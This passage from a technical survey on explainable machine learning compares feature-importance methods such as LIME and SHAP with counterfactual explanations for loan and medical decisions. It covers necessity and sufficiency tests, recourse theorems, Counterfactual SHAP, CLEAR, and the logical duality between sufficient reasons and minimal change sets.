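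LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it. The company gives each loan one of seven grades, based on the credit score and other factors. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of people and SHAP for 73%. When the researchers asked for a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature alone nearly always produced one, but this worked much less often when they asked for several.

Sufficiency was near zero on Adult and German Credit. With a top feature held fixed, DiCE could almost always reverse the decision by changing other features. On LendingClub, the top feature's sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE. It was higher with Wachter's method, but only because that method had trouble finding several different counterfactuals.

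In general, the higher LIME or SHAP ranked a feature, the more often altering it changed the model's decision. The largest exception was on a hospital dataset with 222 features, where the model predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of patients, the third-ranked feature was the triage nurse's rating of how severe the case was.

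These test figures are also stricter than α and β. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so it can supply at most one of eight different counterfactuals. Our applicant's lack of collateral has an α of 1, but its necessity would be 1/8 if the researchers asked for eight. Even the LendingClub grade has only six alternatives. Part of the fall in necessity as researchers ask for more counterfactuals is therefore an artefact of the limited number of values a feature can take.

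The sufficiency test has a similar problem. Our applicant's lack of a guarantor has a β of 3/4, but DiCE could find an exception by adding collateral, and that one exception would be enough to make the measured sufficiency zero. In effect, the test checks whether a feature guarantees the decision, which is a much higher standard than making it likely.

### Should one feature be sufficient?

A defender of LIME can reply that low sufficiency comes from the model and is not by itself a fault of LIME, because single features are rarely sufficient in any model that uses several. No single fact about our applicant guarantees a refusal, so no ranking of her features could put a sufficient one at the top. Mothilal and Tan acknowledge this about their own three-feature model, where even x₁ contributes only 0.4 of the required 0.5.

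They partly answer this reply by also fixing the top three features at once, which gave similarly low sufficiency. But three features out of 20 may not be enough to guarantee the decision either, whichever three are chosen. A fairer test would compare the top three with other sets of three. If another set guaranteed the decision far more often, something would be wrong with the ranking.

Watson and colleagues go further. Instead of scoring features one at a time, their procedure, LENS, searches for the minimal sets of conditions whose sufficiency reaches a threshold the user chooses. It then reports the share of cases with that decision that the sets together cover. With a threshold of 1, LENS would return "no collateral and no guarantor" for our applicant. Watson and colleagues also object that Mothilal and Tan treat features as independent, which is a strong assumption about income, age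 and employment.

In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) later applied the same tests to models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They found DiCE too slow and unreliable with many features, so they changed the feature values directly. To test whether a value was sufficient for a prediction, they gave that value to sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many predictions switched. In some cases, features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were less necessary or less sufficient than features ranked lower.

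This agrees with the earlier results, but the evidence is limited because there were 101 test sites and the four models were right about only 73% to 75% of them when they used every feature. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that a good ranking should follow both necessity and sufficiency. No ranking can do that when necessity and sufficiency order the features differently, as they do whenever an easily reversed decision has several partial causes.

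*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) makes the fairer comparison for a different kind of explanation, the reasons language models give for their own answers. It compares the two or three features a model cites first with the same number of uncited features that have the highest necessity or sufficiency scores.

### Feature responsiveness scores

An applicant who reads a refusal letter is likely to care most about necessity, and only about changes she can make. Cheon and colleagues define a score for this. The responsiveness of feature j is

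μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approve | a is an available action on feature j)

This is the counterfactual form of α, except that it counts only actions the person can take and includes their side effects, such as getting older while waiting for a longer account history. In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore scores 2/3, a guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

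A program computes the score by listing or sampling the records that the person could reach by acting on the feature, then running the model on each. The program only needs to query the model, but someone has to write down the constraints first.

Cheon and colleagues tested lists of the four top-ranked features, which is the number of reasons the US consumer finance regulator recommends giving. They used the HELOC (home equity credit), German Credit and Give Me Some Credit datasets. Each percentage in the table is a share of the applicants whom a logistic regression refused.

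| | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could get approval by changing one feature | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Could get it only by changing several | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Could not get it at all | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| LIME's list had no feature that works alone | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| SHAP's list had no feature that works alone | 77.3 | 100 | 46.8 |

The last two rows need careful reading because a feature that doesn't work alone may still work together with another. LIME's list was therefore not necessarily useless for all of the 92.7%. No list could have helped the 22.2% who had no route to approval. A fairer comparison includes only the people with a one-feature solution. On HELOC, LIME failed to list one for more than four in five of them and SHAP for nearly half. On Give Me Some Credit, LIME failed for about half and SHAP for about a quarter.

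Removing features that people can't change, such as age, from the lists helped a lot on German Credit, where people can change only 9 of the 36 features. LIME's failure rate fell from 91.7% to 59.4% and SHAP's from 100% to 65.1%. On HELOC, where 31 of the 43 features can change, LIME's failure rate fell only to 76.8% and SHAP's to 70.3%. Most of the failures there occur because LIME and SHAP score features highly that can change but don't reverse the decision.

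By definition, lists based on responsiveness scores contain only features that can change the decision on their own. On HELOC, 59% of refused applicants would get no list, and Cheon and colleagues suggest a separate kind of notice for them. The score also counts every available action equally, regardless of effort, so a feature can score highly because enormous changes to it would work.

Telling an applicant to change a responsive feature may be poor advice without an amount and a direction. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100. If he changed nothing else, the model would approve him only if he earned at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model contained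 a feature that could secure approval on its own, at every value past some threshold, by moving in the direction people would expect. A counterfactual point would give each applicant a figure to aim for, though a lender might not want to advise the second applicant to earn less.

None of this means that SHAP's values are incorrect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs one method of choosing the reasons for a credit refusal. The method divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, and the refusal letter names the groups with the largest shares. Those groups explain most of the gap, but the applicant may not need to close most of it to be approved. For the 65-year-old with $2,000 of debt, age explained nearly all of the gap, but paying off the debt would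 have reversed the decision.

### Why one set of scores can't always give stable advice

Suppose someone designed feature scores specifically to give advice, with a positive score meaning "raise this" and a negative score meaning "lower this". Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no such scores can meet two reasonable demands:

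- Recourse sensitivity: whenever the person can get a good enough result by moving a distance of at most δ, the scores point towards a place where she gets it. If there are several such places, any of them will do.
- Robustness: the scores are a continuous function of the input, so that a tiny difference between two people never causes a jump in their scores.

This is different from a counterfactual's robustness to a change of model.

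The proof is easiest to follow with one feature and the model f(x) = x², where a person wants to raise f by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2.

1. Moving left works for everyone at or below 0.75. From 0.75 itself, a move to −1.25 raises f from 0.5625 to 1.5625, which is exactly enough.
2. By symmetry, moving right works for everyone at or above −0.75.
3. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the score there must be negative. Above 0.75 it must be positive.
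4. A continuous score that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75.
5. But everyone in that range can get what they want, and a score of zero gives them no direction. So the score breaks one of the two demands.

For the general theorem, Fokkema and colleagues build a model that is flat in the middle and changes on both sides. People on either side of the middle can succeed only by moving farther from it.

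The theorem needs few assumptions. The person's satisfaction must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. There must be one output that leaves her unsatisfied and another that would satisfy her. The inputs must also include a straight line longer than δ along which she is free to move. This last condition excludes our lender because its features are all yes-or-no, so its applicants can't differ by a tiny amount. The proof uses Euclidean distance, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it to extend to other distance measures.

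The theorem proves only that some models are problematic. If the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the step to the nearest approved point meets both requirements. This is the case for a lender who approves whenever a weighted sum of features is high enough. If a lender instead accepts either a high income or large savings, the region is not convex, and the nearest counterfactual can be a higher income for one applicant and larger savings for another who is almost identical.

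Existing methods fail in different ways. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if there is any within reach, but it is sometimes not robust. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over small random changes to the input, is always continuous but gives a score of zero at x = 0 in the example above. Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the slope-based methods all gave every pixel the same score, so following them would have left the contrast unchanged, whereas darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

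If they had to choose, they would keep recourse and give up robustness, since the scores are meant to help people get a different decision. They also suggest avoiding the choice by returning a set of options instead of a single direction. Suppose people with the same record as the applicant with high credit use are using between 50.4% and 65.1% of their credit, and can change that figure by at most ten percentage points. Someone at 52% has to go down and someone at 63% has to go up, so a single continuous score must fail somewhere between them. But people at 57% and 59% could both receive the same advice, which is to go either below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%.

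## Can feature scores be computed from counterfactuals?

A program can compute feature scores from counterfactuals simply by counting. It generates several counterfactual points for one person, and each feature's score is the share of those points in which the feature changes:

score(j) = (1/k) · Σ [cᵢ differs from x in feature j]

Here x is the person's record, c₁ … cₖ are the counterfactual points, and the square bracket is 1 if the feature changes and 0 if not. The assumption is that a feature matters if reversing the decision often involves changing it.

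One of our applicant's two nearest counterfactuals adds collateral and the other adds a guarantor, so each of those features scores 1/2 and her job scores 0. These scores are a reasonable summary, but they depend on which counterfactuals the program finds. With too much weight on diversity, DiCE returns "add collateral" and "find a guarantor and give up the job". All three features then score 1/2, although giving up her job doesn't help her get the loan.

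### Frequency scores compared with LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and Tan computed these frequency scores from two sources of counterfactuals. DiCE_FA counts the changes in DiCE's counterfactuals, and WachterCF_FA counts the changes in those from Wachter's method, run several times from random starting points. They averaged each feature's score over 200 people per dataset and correlated the averages with those from LIME and SHAP.

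On LendingClub, all four methods agreed well because they all gave the loan grade a high score. On Adult, agreement fell as the number of counterfactuals per person increased. On German Credit, the correlation between DiCE_FA and either LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for any number of counterfactuals requested, and it was sometimes negative. WachterCF_FA correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP on that dataset, and more strongly than it did with DiCE_FA.

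For 98% of the people in the German Credit dataset, DiCE_FA's top two features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th on average. WachterCF_FA's top feature was the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th.

Mothilal and Tan attribute the disagreement to the number of features, because a model with 20 inputs offers many ways to reverse a decision without changing the features LIME ranks highly. This is plausible, and they consider the disagreement useful because the two kinds of score measure different things. But it is hard to believe that the same two features matter most to 98% of borrowers. DiCE's diversity term favors changes to different features, so its counts probably reflect the search as well as the model.

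Counting changes also treats a one-dollar rise in income the same as a $50,000 rise. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) counts a change to a numerical feature only if it exceeds a chosen share of that feature's range. On a dataset of 4,269 loan applications, the credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals and the next feature, the length of the loan, in only 20%. *FLEX* and SHAP ranked the same three features highest, in the same order. The credit score's count fell as the threshold rose, which showed that many of its changes were small. For an applicant, though, a small change that works is best, so a high threshold could hide the most useful feature.

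Keshtmand and colleagues also average the counts over groups of similar cases. In data on traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, they took five severe accidents involving drivers with more than ten years' experience and generated ten counterfactuals for each. Driving experience changed in 42% of these. The counterfactuals gave the drivers less experience, although a reader would naturally assume that more would have made the accidents less severe. The score alone doesn't show which way experience changed. The researchers suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident, but with only five accidents, the result could as easily be a quirk of the model.

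### Counterfactual SHAP

SHAP's scores depend on the background data, so *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) uses counterfactual points as the background. The Shapley formula stays the same, but the features outside S now take their values from the applicant's counterfactuals. This makes the scores more useful, because they explain why the lender refused her when it approved people like her.

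For our applicant, the background would be her two nearest counterfactuals. The missing collateral explains the whole refusal when she is compared with the first, and the missing guarantor explains it when she is compared with the second. Averaged over the two comparisons, each scores 1/2 and her job scores 0. Ordinary SHAP, which compared her with all eight possible applicants, scored the missing guarantor above the missing collateral.

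Counterfactual SHAP also adds a direction to each score:

direction(j) = sign(average value of feature j in the counterfactuals − the applicant's value)

A plus means that she should raise the feature and a minus that she should lower it.

Albini and colleagues tested Counterfactual SHAP on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, with a boosted ensemble of decision trees as the model. For each rejected case, they used the 100 nearest training records with the opposite prediction as the counterfactuals. They then simulated a person who changes only the top few features, in the recommended directions and in random proportions, until the decision flips. They measured the size of a change by the number of percentiles the features move, so going from the median income to the 60th percentile counts as 10. Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes more often than SHAP did with any of three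 standard backgrounds, on all three datasets. The changed records were also closer to real ones.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to ordinary SHAP, which has no directions of its own. The researchers gave it one direction per feature for the whole dataset, while Counterfactual SHAP had directions for each person. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the directions rather than the scores.

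The directions can also be poor advice. In the credit model from the previous section, people using between 50.4% and 65.1% of their credit could get approval by going below that range or slightly above it. Suppose half the counterfactual points are at 50% and half at 66%, so the average is 58%. Someone at 57% is below the average and would be advised to raise her credit use, which would take nine points, when lowering it by seven would be enough. Someone at 59% is nearly identical but would get the opposite advice, and would have to lower hers by nine points when raising it by seven would be enough.

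The explanation also leaves out the amounts, although the program has a hundred counterfactual points for each applicant.

### When counting and Shapley values agree

The frequency scores and the Counterfactual SHAP scores are both 0 for our applicant's job and 1/2 for each of her other features. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini et al.) proves that the two kinds of score match in general after three adjustments.

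- Shapley values must explain the decision and not the model's score. So v(S) becomes the share of counterfactuals for which the original decision returns when the features in S go back to the person's values.
- The count needs normalising. A counterfactual that changes c features gives each of them 1/c instead of 1, so that the scores add up to 1.
- Each counterfactual must be "maximally sparse", which means that undoing any part of its changes restores the original decision.

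With these adjustments, the Shapley values equal the normalised frequency scores. The proof is short:

1. Take a single counterfactual that changes c features. If none of them goes back to the person's value, v is 0.
2. As soon as any one of them goes back, the original decision returns and v is 1. Restoring more of them adds nothing.
3. Features that the counterfactual didn't change have no effect, so they score 0.
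4. The c changed features are interchangeable, because whichever goes back first adds 1 and the others add 0. Shapley values treat interchangeable features equally, so all c scores are the same.
5. The scores add up to the total change in v, which is 1 − 0 = 1. Each changed feature therefore gets 1/c.
6. With several counterfactuals, both methods average the results, so they still agree.

The published proof has a slip in its fourth step. It sets v to 0 when all but one of the changed features revert to their original values, but by the definition of sparsity, v is already 1 when a single one reverts. The theorem still holds because the argument requires only that the features be interchangeable.

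The paper extends the result to other measures of voting power from game theory, because the original decision either holds or doesn't, like a vote that passes or fails. One of these measures, the Banzhaf value, needs rescaling first because its scores don't always add up to 1. With three changed features, for example, each gets 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

Maximal sparsity is sufficient but not necessary for the two scores to agree. If our applicant's counterfactual adds both collateral and a guarantor, undoing either change alone leaves her approved, so the counterfactual isn't maximally sparse. But the two features are interchangeable, and both methods give each a score of 1/2. The paper also gives an exact condition for a single counterfactual, but notes that in practice it amounts to requiring equal Shapley values for all the changed features, so it is of little use as a test.

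The scores differ when a counterfactual contains a change that doesn't affect the decision. For example, our applicant differs from someone who has a guarantor but no job or collateral in two features, the job and the guarantor, so the normalised count gives 1/2 to each. Shapley values on the decision give the guarantor 1 and the job 0, because the lender approves anyone with a guarantor.

### The six-feature example

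Albini and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a model that has six yes-or-no features and returns 1 if

x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄))

The model ignores x₅ and x₆. The person has all six features, so the original decision is 1, and the counterfactual removes the first five. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, uses every sparse counterfactual instead.

| Feature | Shapley value on the decision | Normalised frequency | Either method, averaged over all sparse counterfactuals |
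|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7/12 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 3/12 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 1/12 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₄ | 1/12 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₅ | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count is the same for x₅ as for x₁, although the model never uses x₅. The Shapley values differ between the two, and they also distinguish x₁, which is necessary for the original decision, from features that have substitutes.

The paper's scores are right, but its list of sparse counterfactuals is wrong. By its own definition, the sparse sets of changes are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Removing x₁ alone reverses the decision, and so does removing x₂ together with x₃ or x₄. The paper lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Neither is sparse, because the decision stays reversed when every feature except x₁ is restored.

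The printed sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}, are the minimal sets of features that, if kept, preserve the original decision. This makes them sufficient reasons, but the definition describes minimal change sets. The paper makes the same substitution when it describes x₁ as necessary for the counterfactual, although x₁ is necessary for the original decision. Restoring x₁ alone would not undo the counterfactual, because x₂, x₃ and x₄ would still be missing.

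The last column also shows that scores are only as informative as the counterfactuals they are computed from. Over all three sparse counterfactuals, x₁ and x₂ tie, although x₁ can reverse the decision alone and x₂ can do so only in combination with other features. If the program kept only the smallest sparse counterfactual, x₁ would get a score of 1 and the rest would get 0. Counting and Shapley values would agree perfectly with each other in both cases, even though the scores would differ between the cases.

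### What sparsity changes and what it costs

The same team measured how much each adjustment changes feature rankings on real data. They trained a boosted ensemble of trees on each of the HELOC, Lending Club and Adult datasets. They explained 1,000 decisions per dataset, again with the 100 nearest records as counterfactuals. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

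| Adjustment | Correlation between the rankings before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalising the frequency scores | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Explaining the decision instead of the model's score | 0.89 (0.94 to 0.97 with sparse counterfactuals) |
| Making the counterfactuals sparse, all methods | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| … for frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| … for Shapley values | 0.43 to 0.84 |

Sparsity has a far larger effect than the other two adjustments, especially on frequency scores. The ranking from the original counterfactuals is almost unrelated to the ranking from the sparse ones (0.03). This is to be expected when the counterfactuals are real people, because an approved neighbour is likely to differ at least slightly from the applicant in almost every numerical feature. The count is therefore high for all these features, whether or not the model uses them.

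To make a counterfactual sparse, the researchers' program tries undoing its changes in every combination and keeps the smallest change that still reverses the decision. This can produce a record that resembles no real person. Suppose a lender refuses a 22-year-old with one year in her job, and her nearest approved neighbour is 40 with fifteen years in his job. If the model ignores age, the program will undo the change in age, leaving a 22-year-old with fifteen years of employment.

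That record is useless as advice, but it gives the right scores, with all the credit going to length of employment. Counting the differences from the neighbour, who is a believable person, would give half the credit to age. Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Albini and his co-authors note that sparsity can make explanations less plausible, and on Lending Club that was the largest difference they found among the Shapley-based methods.

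A lender can avoid most of this problem by using Shapley values on the plausible counterfactual. These values give age a score of zero without any pruning, so the applicant can see both a realistic person and correct scores. On tests of necessity, sufficiency and the cost of the recommended changes, the Shapley-based methods performed about equally well with and without sparse counterfactuals, while the performance of the frequency scores varied considerably. Counting how often each feature changes is simpler, but safe only after someone has removed the unnecessary changes.

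### Comparing successful and failed counterfactuals

A program that searches for counterfactuals usually tries many changes that don't work, and counting ignores them. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use them as a control group. They generate 50 points that reverse the decision and 50 that don't, then estimate how each feature's values are distributed in the two groups. If p and q are the two distributions, the feature's score is

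1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the successful points have incomes spread evenly from $30,000 to $50,000 and the failed ones from $20,000 to $40,000. They share half of each distribution, so the integrals are 1/2 and 3/2 and income scores 2/3. A feature that the search changes at random would have similar distributions in both groups and score near 0, which corrects the main fault of frequency scores.

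On data about diabetes and heart disease, CID's four highest-ranked features often differed from those of the other methods. For diabetes, SHAP and LIME shared 84% of their top four, and DiCE's frequency scores shared 67% with SHAP and 71% with LIME. CID shared only 46% with DiCE, 53% with LIME and 57% with SHAP. Conti and colleagues see the difference as a complementary view of the model. But the diabetes data have eight features, and two random choices of four would share 50% on average. Agreement this close to chance could mean that CID's rankings contain information that the others lack, or that they are mostly noise. CID's scores did vary more than DiCE's when the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times for one person.

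To decide between these readings, they replaced features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. For diabetes, replacing CID's features produced the largest fall (0.54, against 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME and 0.05 for DiCE). For heart disease, CID and LIME were roughly level at 1.8, ahead of SHAP (1.4) and DiCE (1.2). This is some evidence for CID, and DiCE's frequency scores came last both times. But the paper's formula averages differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the heart disease figures must be on some other scale.

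### Checking a regression against counterfactuals

The methods so far compute scores from counterfactuals and then mostly discard the counterfactuals. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, keep both and use the counterfactuals to check the scores. They follow Woodward, who holds that an explanation needs both a statement of what would have changed the outcome and a generalisation about how the outcome depends on the inputs. A list of counterfactuals lacks the generalisation. LIME's regression supplies one, but LIME doesn't measure how accurate the regression is at the point where the decision changes.

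Their method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression), works like this:

1. Change one feature at a time in small steps, querying the black box, until the decision flips. This gives the true boundary value for each feature that can reverse the decision alone.
2. Generate 50,000 synthetic records and label them with the black box.
3. Select about 200 near the person, balanced so that they extend from her record to just past the decision boundary.
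4. Fit a regression that passes through her own prediction. It may include squared terms and interactions between features.
5. Use the regression to calculate where each boundary value ought to be.
6. Report the difference between the calculated and the true value as the error, and adjust the regression if the errors are too large.

In one example, a neural network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes, and her glucose is 0.537 on a standardised scale. With her blood pressure filled in, the regression is

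w = −0.04 + 1.73 · glucose − 0.31 · glucose²

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At her present glucose, w is 0.80 and the probability is 0.69, as it should be. (The paper first prints the squared term with a plus sign, which would give 0.73.) The decision changes at a probability of 0.5, where w is 0. Solving the equation puts the boundary at a glucose of about 0.025, a drop of 0.512. The network actually changes its decision after a drop of 0.557, so the error is 0.045.

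White and d'Avila Garcez count an estimate as faithful if its error is below 0.25. They explained 100 predictions on each of five datasets and did the same calculation with LIME's regressions:

| Share of boundary values with an error below 0.25 | Adult | Iris | Diabetes | Credit card default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
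| CLEAR, with the true boundary points added to the regression data | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

The last row overstates CLEAR's performance, because those regressions were fitted to data that included the correct answers, each with ten times the weight of an ordinary record. The middle row is a fairer test, and there CLEAR still beats LIME by 42 percentage points on average. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME's designers never meant people to calculate counterfactuals from it, but they argue that a good explanation ought to support such calculations.

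The most useful result from the work on CLEAR is probably that a surrogate can look nearly perfect by the usual measures and still mislead someone who asks how much she needs to change. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, CLEAR's regressions accounted for 97% of the variation in the nearby data and classified 98% of it correctly, but only 59% of their estimated boundary values had an error below 0.25. Detecting this problem requires the true boundary values.

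CLEAR comes closer to Research Challenge 1 than the other score-based methods because its report lists the true counterfactual values, the regression and the errors side by side. For one patient with a 0.72 probability of diabetes, the report shows that lowering glucose from 0.24 to −1.08 would reverse the prediction. The regression puts the boundary at −0.72, so the error is fairly large, and a doctor reading the report can see that −1.08 is the value to trust.

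CLEAR has three practical weaknesses. It looks only for counterfactuals that change one feature, although Cheon and colleagues found that many applicants can get approval only by changing several. Its best regressions can have fourteen or more terms, which few applicants would want to read, although CLEAR's report lets users fill in the features they don't care about and see a shorter equation. CLEAR also took 40 to 80 minutes to explain 100 predictions on a desktop computer of the time.

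### Newer methods for neural networks, images and random forests

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) searches for feasible, plausible and diverse counterfactuals for a neural network, and also scores each feature's influence on the search. It handles models with more than two outcomes, whereas most research on counterfactuals considers only two.

Images need a different approach, because a tiny change to many pixels can reverse a classifier's decision without any visible difference, so counting the changed pixels would not be informative. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) instead alter a compressed representation of the image, which keeps the result realistic. They then use a separate dataset of image descriptions to score how much each described characteristic has changed. They demonstrate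 this on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. The viewer can compare the altered image with the scores.

*Local MDI+* (2025) does the reverse, using feature scores to find counterfactuals for random forests. It computes feature scores for every person in the data. To explain one person's prediction, it finds the person with a different prediction whose scores are most similar, and presents that person as the counterfactual. This doesn't contradict the finding that scores alone can't reveal what to change, because the scores are used only to choose among real records. The chosen records were closer to the original person than those chosen using scores from LIME or SHAP. A direct search for the nearest record would do at least as well on that measure, so the reason to use scores is instead that matching on them tends to select people who are similar in the features that matter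 to the prediction, while allowing differences in the rest.

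## What does logic prove about sufficient rules and minimal changes?

*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that someone with the full list of sufficient reasons for a decision can work out the full list of minimal changes that would reverse it, and vice versa, without looking at the model again. The theorem gives unification a mathematical basis, but it applies only to complete lists, which can be long and hard to compute.

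### Each list determines the other

Let v be the applicant's record and f the model.

- A set A of features is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the applicant's values on A. It is a sufficient reason if it stops being sufficient as soon as we drop any feature.
- A set B of features can reverse the decision if f(x) ≠ f(v) for some input x that differs from v only on B. It is a minimal change set if it loses this ability as soon as we drop any feature.

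Fixing A guarantees the decision exactly when no change to the remaining features can reverse it. The proof relies on this fact:

1. A sufficient set A and a set B that can reverse the decision always share a feature. Otherwise the change to B would leave all of A as it was, and A guarantees the old decision.
2. Take any set H that shares a feature with every sufficient reason, and suppose that changing H could not reverse the decision. Then fixing everything outside H would guarantee it, so there would be a sufficient reason entirely outside H. But H shares a feature with every sufficient reason, so this is impossible, and changing H can reverse the decision after all.
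3. So the sets that can reverse the decision are exactly those that share a feature with every sufficient reason. The minimal change sets are the minimal sets of this kind.
4. The same argument with the two roles swapped shows that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal change set.

Mathematicians call such a set a minimal hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a direct proof, similar to the one above, for the more general case where some input values are unknown.

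| Case | Sufficient reasons | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Our applicant: a job, no collateral, no guarantor | {collateral, guarantor} | {collateral}, {guarantor} |
| The stricter lender, and an applicant with no job or collateral | {job}, {collateral} | {job, collateral} |
| x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄)), with every feature present | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃, x₄} | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₂, x₄} |

The sufficient reasons and minimal changes swap between the first two rows. Our applicant has one reason with two parts, so changing either part is enough. The second applicant has two separate reasons, so she must change both. For the model in the last row, Albini and his co-authors printed the sufficient reasons where the minimal change sets should have been.

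### What one counterfactual reveals

Suppose the lender tells our applicant only that collateral would have reversed the refusal. She can conclude that every sufficient reason for the refusal includes her lack of collateral, but not that this is the whole reason. A program that built a rule from this one counterfactual would produce "no collateral, so refuse", which is wrong for half of the possible applicants without collateral.

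A counterfactual that changes more features reveals less about the reasons. In the last row of the table, {x₂, x₃} shows that each reason contains x₂ or x₃, but not which reason contains which feature.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change set. The two kinds of explanation therefore always identify the same features as relevant to a decision. For our applicant, neither list includes her job, although collateral would help her only if she kept her job.

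With three or more outcomes, the theorem covers changes to any other decision, not changes to a particular one. In Amgoud and Cooper's outing example, the model picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. Only changing her hobby to skiing would make it pick the mountain. We can apply the theorem to this contrast by treating the beach and the cinema as a single outcome, "not the mountain". This gives the reason "she likes reading", which explains why the model didn't pick the mountain. The reason it picked the cinema also includes the freezing weather, since on a hot day it would have picked the beach.

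### Computing both lists

A program can build the two lists together by guessing a reason and looking for a counterexample. For our applicant, the method of Ignatiev and colleagues could go like this:

1. Guess that nothing needs to stay fixed for the lender to refuse. This is wrong, since some applicants are approved, and the counterexample yields the change set {guarantor}.
2. Guess the smallest set that hits this change set, "no guarantor". This is also wrong, because adding collateral reverses the decision. The second change set is {collateral}.
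3. Guess "no guarantor and no collateral". A solver finds no counterexample, so this is a sufficient reason.
4. No other minimal set hits both change sets, so both lists are complete.

They ran this on boosted ensembles with 50 trees per class, for every record in six datasets. All figures are averages per explained record.

| | Sufficient reasons | Features in each | Minimal change sets | Features in each | Seconds for both lists |
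|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| German Credit | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |

A lender could print the complete explanation in a letter for the Lending data, but for German Credit it would be too long for anyone to read. Someone would have to choose which items to include, and a partial list no longer determines the reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer change sets because they are shorter.

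Minimal changes are easier to list for decision trees. If the features are yes-or-no, a program can take each path to the other decision, list the applicant's features that don't match it, and discard any list that contains a smaller one. The remaining lists are all the minimal change sets. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. The time needed to list all the sufficient reasons can grow faster than that.

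LORE's count of violated conditions does nearly the same thing, except that it keeps only the shortest lists and works on a surrogate, so it guarantees nothing about the black box. The theorem also exposes a flaw in LORE's factual rules. In the 2018 tree for the 22-year-old clerk, every path to a loan requires another job or a higher income. The clerk's only sufficient reason is therefore the job together with the income, and the condition "age 25 or under" in the factual rule is redundant. An older clerk with the same income would also be refused. (In the 2019 version, older clerks with a car get the loan, so the age condition does some work.)

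### Feature scores from either list

The same logic can produce feature scores. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, argues that Shapley's formula is sound but that SHAP can mislead people because of how it assigns values to sets of features. One proposed replacement gives a set the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. For our applicant, the missing collateral and missing guarantor then score 1/2 each and her job scores 0, whereas SHAP gave the job a small score in her favour.

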